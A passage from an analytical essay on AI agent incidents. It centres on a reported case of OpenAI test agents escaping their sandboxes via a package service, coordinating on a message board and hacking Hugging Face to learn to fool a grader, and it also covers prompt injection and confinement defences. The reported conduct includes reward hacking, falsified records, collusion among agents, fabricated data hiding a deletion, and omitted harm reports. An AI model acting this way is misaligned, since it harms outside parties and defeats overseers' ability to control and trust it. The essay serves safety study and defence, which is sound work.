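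Closing the connection would have prevented all three break-ins, but the models behaved differently from one another. An internal research model assumed the machines it found were part of the exercise, and stopped once it concluded that one of them was real. Until then it was doing what Anthropic had asked. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued anyway. In two of those runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 is harder to classify because it noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model during a test). That description is fair for the research model's run, but it fits Opus 4.7's runs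 less well.

### Penetration tests of two commercial agents

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. Earlier research had mostly examined open-source agents, and the team wanted to know whether commercial products, which are subject to stricter coding standards and reviews, had the same weaknesses.

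One product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, then finds the faulty lines and proposes a repair. The testers had its source code and an isolated copy to attack. They considered an outsider who could only read a project's code and file bug reports, and an owner who could also change the code. With only the outsider's access, the testers could hide instructions in a bug report, a form of prompt injection, to corrupt the assistant's proposed repairs and run their own commands on the machine that hosted it. That machine could also reach stored copies of subscribers' code.

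The other product was a platform on which customers build their own agents. Here the attacker was a customer, and the platform ran whatever code the customer supplied. When the testers asked for code that would give them control of the host, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A better-behaved model would have made little difference, because a separate feature let the testers run code without involving the model at all. The environment also allowed unrestricted outgoing connections, contained exposed sensitive files, and kept data from one session to the next.

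The GitHub team held that anyone who tagged a bug report for the assistant was consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". It had also relied on a list of permitted commands, which the testers got past, and on cloud monitoring that raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. Eykholt and colleagues regard many of the flaws that researchers find in agents as familiar from earlier computer systems. That gives the security framing some support, but two products are a small sample, and penetration testers look for security flaws, so their results can't show how often agents fail in other ways.

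### Harm within permitted access

Cursor, the company behind the coding tool in the PocketOS case, used an AI support agent to answer customers. When they asked about a login bug, the agent told them it was expected behaviour under a single-device policy that did not exist. Wang, Zhu and colleagues recount that customers complained publicly and some reported cancelling. The agent needed no special access, because answering customers was its job. A person could have checked every reply, but that would have left little reason to use the agent. The same collection includes an A$440,000 report by the consultancy Deloitte, whose fabricated research and quotations were discovered only after publication.

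One incident can also contain both kinds of failure. After the Replit agent deleted the database, it fabricated data to cover up the error, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). Tighter permissions would have prevented the deletion but would not have addressed the agent's dishonesty.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has so far listed 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* where agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 combine deception with going beyond the task. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests, where it found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, a form of reward hacking. METR points out that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could catch every case.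 If such monitoring counts as an ordinary control, these cases could move up a row in the table. But catching a cheat afterwards doesn't prevent it, and the user still doesn't have working code.

Some harm involves neither a breach nor disobedience by the AI. Families have sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, over the deaths of users who were minors. Wang, Zhu and colleagues include the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a relationship with one of these chatbots, which allegedly fed an "obsessive attachment". The chatbot sent messages to someone who wanted them, on a service built for that purpose. An age check might have kept the boy off the service, but it would have restricted his access, not the AI's, and it would not protect a vulnerable adult. Training the chatbot better or not offering the product to children might also have helped.

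### What the incident counts show

No public database sorts incidents by both questions. Wang, Alam and colleagues come closest. They collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked each against the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 records and found that two conflicted with their sources. For example, according to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

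They then narrowed the list to 199 incidents in which an agent's own decision caused the harm or gave an attacker what they wanted. Two AI models from different companies labeled each incident with the cause closest to that decision, and a third settled disagreements. One of the researchers checked 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the label every time.

| Cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
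|---|---|---|
| Following instructions from an untrusted source (prompt injection) | 82 | 2 |
| Taking a drastic step without the check a human process would require | 27 | 21 |
| Leaving the scope of the task | 27 | 10 |
| Acting on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Breaking an explicit rule | 8 | 7 |
| Malicious components, fabrication and other causes | 30 | 9 |

Prompt injection leads the full list mainly because researchers demonstrate it so often. It accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks they showed on real products. Of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm, 62 had no attacker, so only about one in seven counts as a security failure if the term requires an attack. If it means a failure that ordinary controls would have stopped, good candidates are the wrong-target and missing-check cases, which make up 44 of the 72, or 61%. But the claim that controls would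 have stopped them is an inference from the labels, because nobody reviewed the cases to see whether a particular control would have worked.

The replications partly test whether ordinary controls prevent the harm. In 108 replications, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions. Wang, Alam and colleagues reran about half of the replications with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' own fixes, and harm fell to between 1% and 7% of sessions. Some harm returned when they adapted the test to get around a defence. Requiring a simulated user to confirm actions eliminated the harm, but one model then finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 with no defence. Because this requirement also stopped much of the work, it barely counts as an ordinary control.

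Another set of tests kept the agents' access the same but added a warning that named the hazard and its consequences. Harm fell for all five models, to one session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A warning can only work by changing what the model decides to do. Many of these incidents could therefore have been prevented by changing either the agent's access or the model's decision, so calling them security failures or model failures is somewhat arbitrary. Warnings did less for models that ignored them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had seen the hazard and went ahead anyway in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions.

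*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a second count, with 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Of the 184 that involve actual harm, 92 come from attacks and 87 from failures with no adversary. The registry also covers self-directed physical machines and attacks in which the AI was only the target. Limiting it to generative AI that acted itself leaves 81 harmful records, of which 44 (54%) come from attacks, compared with about 14% in the first collection. The shares probably differ because the two teams had different rules for what to include. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. They also found that for 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how any control performed, so the question about ordinary controls remains open in most cases.

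The claim looks weaker outside tool-using agents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues took 695 incidents from two public databases, many of them involving chatbots, and gave each one or more labels for what went wrong between the person and the AI. The most common label, applied to 261 incidents, was that the AI went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. That category extends beyond security problems to cases such as an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. In 224 incidents, people couldn't tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it, a problem that access permissions do little to solve.

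Researchers who look for misalignment also find many cases of it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) identified 698 incidents of AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned goals between October 2025 and March 2026, in more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared on X.

The evidence supports the claim that in most publicly reported cases where a tool-using agent did real-world harm without an attacker, a familiar control would probably have prevented or limited the harm. None of these counts supports the broader claim that most AI failures have been security failures.

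### Why quiet errors go missing

A company notices within minutes that its database is gone, but it may never notice a wrong figure in a forecast, or a job applicant whom an agent rejected for a bad reason, because the logs show an authorised account doing permitted work. Only 6 of the 199 incidents in Wang, Alam and colleagues' collection are fabrications, which can hardly reflect how often AI makes things up. Agents don't reliably report the harm they cause, either. In the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

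By contrast, some people's job is to find and publish security flaws. Kumar and colleagues classify 199 of their records as vulnerabilities that researchers or vendors disclosed, and only two of those involved actual harm. The largest source in their registry is one independent researcher's website. They note that people seldom report controls that work, so we can't tell from the record how many disasters ordinary permission checks have prevented.

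The general databases have similar problems. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from the public and from experts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 additions between May and July 2026. Classifying incidents by hand is difficult at that rate, and MIT's tracker uses language models to sort its entries (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). MIT warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that voluntary databases also tend to leave out an agent's written reasoning. Without it, investigators often can't tell whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or ignored them.

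Some breaches also go unrecorded. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed. Companies that publish more also look worse. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's own reports on its models. These gaps could make the share of security failures look too high or too low, though errors that set off no alarm and cause no damage seem the most likely to be missing from every list.

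Reviewing a complete set of runs, including the uneventful ones, would be better. Anthropic's review did this and found trouble in six of 141,006 runs. But the reviewers were looking for models that had reached the internet, so the total would not include a model that cheated without leaving its test environment.

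## Was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face a failure of security or of alignment?

The attack on Hugging Face is unusually well documented for an AI incident. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August 2026, in a technical report and a shorter summary. The same day, two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI agreed the investigation's scope with the researchers and could remove confidential details, but it did not pay them.

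### What happened

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a set of 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to attack a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. But all the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet.

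According to OpenAI, the trouble began during training runs in May. Agents that lacked a file they needed left notes on the package service asking other agents for it, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. In late June, agents doing ExploitGym tasks took administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the security flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. By then it had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

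By the early hours of 8 July, agents had regained internet access through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Later that day they set up a new message board, where about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several clusters.

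About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud company, and stored what they needed in somebody's account on another service, which OpenAI doesn't name. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

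Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until a week after the breach. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own network set off an alarm, and a day later the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI went public on 21 July. Hugging Face eventually reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

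The transcripts suggest that the agents broke in mainly to learn how to fool the program grading them, although the first reports said they wanted to steal the answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to find out how the grader worked so that they could fool it, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the whole effort did not improve the agents' scores.

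### What OpenAI had left out

The test lacked most of the safeguards OpenAI relies on for its customers' agents. In its products, software screens out dangerous hacking requests, and a second model can review risky actions before the agent takes them. The agent also gets a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which in OpenAI's coding product Codex encourages it to stay within bounds. OpenAI also had monitors that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.

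A more basic weakness in the isolation was that the boundary between the sandboxes and the outside world ran through the package service, a program for fetching things from outside. Until early July, many of the agents also shared a single login for it. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, argued that OpenAI should probably have found a way to cut its test environment off from the rest of the world, though he acknowledged that outsiders don't know the details of the set-up. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, thought the agents were neither well sandboxed nor well monitored.

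Cutting the connection would probably count as an ordinary control. People who study computer viruses worked on disconnected machines long before AI agents existed, and OpenAI could have copied many of the necessary packages into the sandboxes beforehand. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026) that full isolation is annoying and expensive for a company that serves models at this scale. But on 20 July, once OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked the sandboxes' outgoing connections and then removed the package service from them.

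OpenAI had already tried repairing individual flaws when it rebuilt the service in early July. It fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator control, withdrew the shared login and restricted the requests agents could make, but the agents got out again within hours of the restart. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that known methods would have prevented the attack is therefore plausible if it means removing the route to the internet, but much less plausible if it means repairing flaws one by one, because agents that are good at finding flaws and keep looking for them can exploit the next one.

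### How the agents came to behave this way

Security explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face. OpenAI's explanation of why they tried begins with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever earned a reward is strengthened. If an agent cheats and the grader doesn't notice, training strengthens the cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. In its written reasoning, the agent briefly questioned whether this was allowed, then dismissed the question with "We just need solve. Fine."

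OpenAI searched its records of past training for similar behaviour. Over the runs that contributed to the research model, cheating became more common, as did probing parts of the computer system unrelated to the task. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data, rose sharply in one run. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging began as a side effect of teaching models to work in teams, where contacting other agents is useful and permitted. These findings come from OpenAI alone, because the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

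Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Unsolved tasks aren't necessarily impossible, but ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken in the intended way. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and gave some agents very large reasoning budgets. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to end up on the message board.

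OpenAI describes the result as an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that the combination was no coincidence, since large sets of tasks will always contain broken ones and companies deliberately make models persistent because it is useful. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because OpenAI itself says that it can't ensure that every training problem has an intended solution. A model that is safe only when all its tasks are possible therefore isn't safe in practice.

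The agents understood what they were supposed to do. Their instructions clearly limited them to the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned that attacking it was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it had no authority to harm real systems. When a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped treated this as permission and carried on.

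More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and one agent vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But scruples rarely changed what the agents did, and Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a human. There was far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They acknowledge this as a weakness in the evidence, since that model had taken part in the attack.

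### Did the agents go rogue?

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had done what it was asked to do, by cheating, and had not gone rogue. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence similarly said in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that the models had pursued their assigned goal in an unexpected way and showed no sign of pretending to pursue one goal while pursuing another.

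Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying malicious goals. Hobbhahn also disputes that the system did as it was told, because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if this incident didn't convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, nothing would. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had recently told Fortune that newer models in general were more inclined to cheat, lie and scheme to reach a goal.

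In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists the mitigating circumstances, including that the test was about hacking and that OpenAI had removed some of the usual guardrails. He then argues that an AI "only doing what it was told" is what misalignment was always going to look like, since the imaginary paperclip maximiser also obeys its instructions. Mowshowitz similarly argues that an employee who robs banks can't excuse it by saying the boss told them to make money.

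Most of these experts spoke before the August reports, which weaken the claim that the agents simply stuck to their assignment. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. One that had a very large budget left agreed to end its run early after others urged it to sacrifice itself. Neither action was part of the task OpenAI had set. Some agents also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions to test ways of fooling the automated grader. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people.

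Woodward is right in a narrower sense of "rogue". Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and one that has escaped its developer's servers and is acting to evade human control. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. They were still misaligned by the definition used here.

### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

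After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the light prompts it uses to test research models with the system prompt and harness from its products. The production set-up could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100.

The result is striking but hard to interpret. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the original rate or the number of runs. The technical report identifies the product as ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. OpenAI also doesn't say which model it tested, and by 25 July it had stopped running the main model behind the attack. Mowshowitz is willing to believe the result but considers it the least anyone should expect of a product.

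Even a genuine hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the breach. If each agent independently has a probability p of breaking out, the chance that at least one of n agents gets out is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. With n at 10,000, an escape is practically certain if p is 1%, and still about 63% likely if p is 0.01%. These values of p are invented, but they show why a low rate of misbehaviour is a poor substitute for a barrier when there are many attempts. The odds in July were even worse because an agent that found a way out could tell the others, although agents with better instructions might have been slower to follow it.

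### Is a system prompt security or alignment?

OpenAI's technical report discusses the production set-up under the heading of "system-level guardrails", which makes it sound like security, while the shorter summary lists system prompts among the mechanisms that "reduce misalignment". Mowshowitz worries that this confuses treating the symptoms of misalignment with curing it.

A system prompt doesn't fit the definition of control. Like the code freeze at Replit, it comes from outside the model but doesn't remove any of the model's access, so it works only if the model follows it.

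A prompt doesn't quite amount to alignment training either, since it leaves the weights unchanged, and the same model may behave well with the prompt and badly without it. A prompt can bring out good behaviour that training has already made possible, so its success depends on the model's existing alignment. If the prompt was responsible for most of the hundredfold drop, the experiment supports the alignment reading more than it seems to. The drop would then have come mostly from a change in what the agents chose to do, while their skills and the insecure sandbox stayed the same.

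But the harness changed at the same time, and a harness can contain real controls, such as requiring permission for certain actions. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness, OpenAI would have to test the production prompt with the research harness and the research prompt with the production harness. Its published account doesn't show that it has. Testing the production prompt on agents that can read messages from others would also be useful, because in July a single "GO" overcame one agent's objections.

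The second model that reviews risky actions is easier to classify as a control, because it can block an action regardless of the first model's goals, though it must itself behave as intended. OpenAI ran its reviewer over records from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined.

OpenAI also says that another control, the monitoring system it runs now, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to stop the attack, provided somebody ended the run. But OpenAI had since studied the incident and improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so detecting this attack was a fairly easy test. The claim shows that the agents' written reasoning contained enough evidence to detect the attack, but not that the monitors available in early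 July would have detected it.

### The same agents in a better sandbox

If OpenAI had isolated the agents properly and changed nothing else, Hugging Face would have been safe, but the agents would still have had impossible tasks, large budgets and a habit of cheating. They would probably have attacked whatever else was in the sandbox, starting with the grader and the records of their own work.

After 13 July, once Hugging Face had revoked the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents noted that their access no longer worked and waited. In that respect the control worked. But agents also turned back to OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster. Some of them ran on a different research model, which used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of the package service. The lockout may not have caused this, since attacks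 on OpenAI's systems had begun earlier, but these events suggest that closing off one target leaves agents like these free to work on another.

Good isolation would have protected outsiders, but it would also have hidden the problem from the public, and perhaps from OpenAI, whose test results would still have been unreliable. There is evidence that the cheating isn't peculiar to OpenAI's sandbox. Mowshowitz cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%. Nolan reports that METR couldn't confidently measure Sol's abilities because the model cheated too often. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Meta, like Anthropic, has since made a similar admission about its own AI.

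A sealed sandbox is also practical only during testing. Customers want agents that can use the internet, log in to accounts and install software, so OpenAI can't protect the world from a released model by disconnecting it. Mowshowitz concludes that a stronger sandbox is not the answer, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks efforts to harden test environments will eventually fail. Still, a developer that doesn't yet know how its model behaves has good reason to test it in a strong sandbox.

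If every agent had behaved like the few that refused, there would have been no attack, even if the sandbox had leaked just as badly. The package service would still have been open to the next model, though, and OpenAI could not have known in advance that all its agents would refuse. The agents that did refuse told no human what they had seen, so their good behaviour protected nobody else. Better-aligned agents would have reported the attack, or at least stopped and said that the task was impossible. OpenAI says it is now expanding the graders that reward models for stopping when a task is impossible and saying so.

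### What follows for the security framing

The attack meets both criteria used to sort the earlier incidents, because an ordinary control would probably have stopped it and the agents did something their developer would have forbidden. It belongs in the same group as PocketOS and the British government's test, but was on a far larger scale.

Security measures were faster to put in place in this case. OpenAI cut off the sandboxes' outgoing connections within about a day of the alarm. Changing how its models behave takes far longer, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence that the models were better aligned. A company in OpenAI's position on 7 July should have removed the connection first. Over a longer period, the training records support giving priority to alignment, because the cheating was growing while the sandbox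 stayed much the same.

The attack provides the least evidence on whether security could be sufficient. The agents were trying to pass a test. They posted their plans on a shared board, rarely tried to hide from people and, as far as anyone has found, made no attempt to survive being switched off. Controls that would have stopped them might fail against an AI that was trying to escape. The agents' success in a poorly isolated environment also doesn't show that they would have broken out of a well-built one. The most informative experiment would put the same research model in a properly sealed environment, and a differently trained version in a copy of the old one. OpenAI has locked away the model's weights, a sensible security measure that makes this experiment unlikely.

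## How do access restrictions work on an AI agent?

Restricting an AI agent's access is a new version of the old problem of running a program that one doesn't trust. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence, but there is usually no sign if it passes the data to its owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

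The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information out. Some leaks go through storage, such as a file the owner reads later. Others go through channels the program needs for its job. For example, the owner has to see a copy of the bill, and the program could encode data in the amounts. Information can also leak through covert channels, which nobody designed for communication. A program could vary how heavily it loads the computer, and a second program could read the message from the changes in speed. Lampson thought a designer could block all of these channels, but suggested limiting how much a covert channel can carry if blocking it would take too many resources.

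The user of an AI agent is like Lampson's customer, who wants to use a program without letting it leak his data. A completely isolated agent couldn't leak the user's email, but it also couldn't send replies. Every useful agent therefore has some channels to the outside, and the designer has to decide which ones to allow and how much can pass through them.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) offered eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. The best known is least privilege. The paper also distinguished protection from the prevention of mistakes. A safeguard that a user can deliberately bypass may prevent many accidents but has little value against an attack. The code freeze at Replit was such a safeguard.

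### Six limits on a coding agent

A coding agent like the one at PocketOS first needs its own identity. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the system to check every access to every object, which requires reliably identifying who made each request. An agent that works under an engineer's account, as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon, has all of the engineer's permissions, and the logs may not show which of them took a given action.

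The agent also needs narrow credentials that expire. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing all access by default and granting only what somebody has justified, because people complain when a missing permission stops their work, but access that an administrator forgot to block can go unnoticed. Here the agent would get a token that can change only the test copy of the database and stops working when the job should be over. Expiry limits the damage when people lose track of tokens. OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and could use them only because the tokens still worked.

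A sandbox limits which files and programs the agent can access on the machine where it runs. The operator should wipe the sandbox between jobs, because Lampson's rules forbid a confined program from keeping data from one run to the next. The agent-building platform that IBM's testers attacked broke this rule by keeping data between sessions.

Blocking network routes prevents the agent from sending out what it finds in the sandbox. The safest arrangement blocks all outgoing connections except those to the few addresses the job requires. Data could still leak through any permitted address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on defending agents inside companies, points out that if the rules permit outgoing email, an agent under an attacker's influence can put sensitive data in a plausible message.

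The system can require a person to approve irreversible actions. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this arrangement to a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys. It works only if the agent can't obtain the second key and the person holding it can judge the request. Eykholt and colleagues found that attackers could hide instructions from the person approving a job but not from the agent. Reviewers also get tired of frequent requests. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message when tired from jet lag. It is better to require approval only for the few actions that need it.

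The last limit is the ability to undo. The company can keep backups on storage that the agent's token can't reach, or delay each deletion by a day so that someone can cancel it. This works for damaged data but not for leaked data, because the company can't take back what someone has already read. It can still try to detect the leak and respond. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, a commander who knows that the enemy has seen a military plan can draw up a new one. They add that computer systems rarely rely on detection, because a clever attacker can erase the evidence.

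### How a hostile email uses the assistant's permissions

Suppose an assistant can read its user's email, open the user's files and send messages in the user's name. The user asks it to summarise new emails and answer any routine ones. One email, from a stranger, contains instructions for the assistant to find the company's payroll file and send it to an outside address.

The stranger has no access to the company's systems and can only send an email, as anyone can. But the assistant reads the email because the user asked it to, and it may treat the stranger's text as part of its instructions. When it tries to open the payroll file, the request carries the user's permissions, so the file server allows it. The mail server allows the assistant to send the file for the same reason. Both checks work correctly, since the user is entitled to open the file and send messages, but neither determines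 whether the user or the stranger prompted the action.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it holds authority from one party and another party tricks it into misusing that authority. The term comes from a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The computing company Tymshare let its compiler write to the directory where it recorded usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the bills because it had permission to write to that directory.

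Hardy concluded that the compiler acted with authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. The remedy was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing file without already having one.

The designer of the email assistant can start by removing permissions. Each row of this table changes only one permission.

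| Change | Risk that goes | Risk that remains | Usefulness that goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant drafts messages but can't send them | Messages that leave without the user seeing them | A misleading summary, or a harmful draft that the user sends unread | Replies while the user is busy or away |
| It sends messages only to colleagues | A direct leak to the stranger | False messages to colleagues in the user's name | Replies to customers and suppliers |
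| It can't open files | A leak of payroll or other documents | A leak of anything in the mailbox | Answers that draw on documents |
| It opens only one project's folder | A leak of files outside that folder | A leak of the folder or the mailbox | Answers that draw on other files |
| It can't read email | Hostile instructions that arrive by email | Hostile instructions in files that outsiders wrote | Summaries and replies, which are most of the job |

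Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta" for agents. This kind of leak requires all three, so removing any one should prevent it. But a mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content. Blocking the assistant's access to the payroll files therefore protects only those files, and the assistant could still forward last year's contract negotiations from the mailbox.

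Stopping the assistant from sending messages looks like the best trade-off in the table, because the user keeps the summaries and the drafts. It works less well for someone who gets 200 emails a day, because they would soon be approving drafts without reading them. A more precise rule would let the assistant send messages freely until a stranger's text could have influenced what it sends or to whom. To apply that rule, the system must track where each piece of information came from.

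### Why a language model mixes instructions with data

Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, an attack on databases. Some websites built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor typed part of a command, the database ran it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

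Language models have no such separation. As Willison explains, the user's request and the stranger's email enter the model as one stream of tokens, the fragments of text it processes. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream and ignore them in another. Filters that recognise attacks can help, but Willison considers a 99% success rate inadequate against deliberate attackers.

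Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar position in December 2025. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes efforts to detect attacks, train models to put real instructions first, and mark for the model which text is data. These are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't make. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be.

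The NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could redesign the compiler to use the right authority for each file, but a model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency advises designers to reduce both the risk of an attack and its impact, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. This advice favours controls outside the model.

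### Restoring the separation outside the model

A designer can use two models if one can't keep instructions and data apart. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a planning model that has tools but is never given untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. The planning model can instruct the system to show the user "summary 1" without being given the summary's text.

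Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and adds that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Someone who has tampered with the notes can't add a new step to the plan, but can replace Bob's address. The assistant then carries out the right plan and sends the document to the wrong person. DeepMind's defence, CaMeL (for "capabilities for machine learning"), closes the gap by tracking where data came from. Willison explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

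1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email. Anything computed from the address carries the same label.
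5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the label against a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

The labels have a long history. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a system called ADEPT that labelled each file with the highest secrecy level of anything used to make it. In the payroll example, a program that summarises email and sends routine replies would have no step that opens the payroll file. The stranger's email could not add one, though it could still distort the summary.

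### What the separation costs

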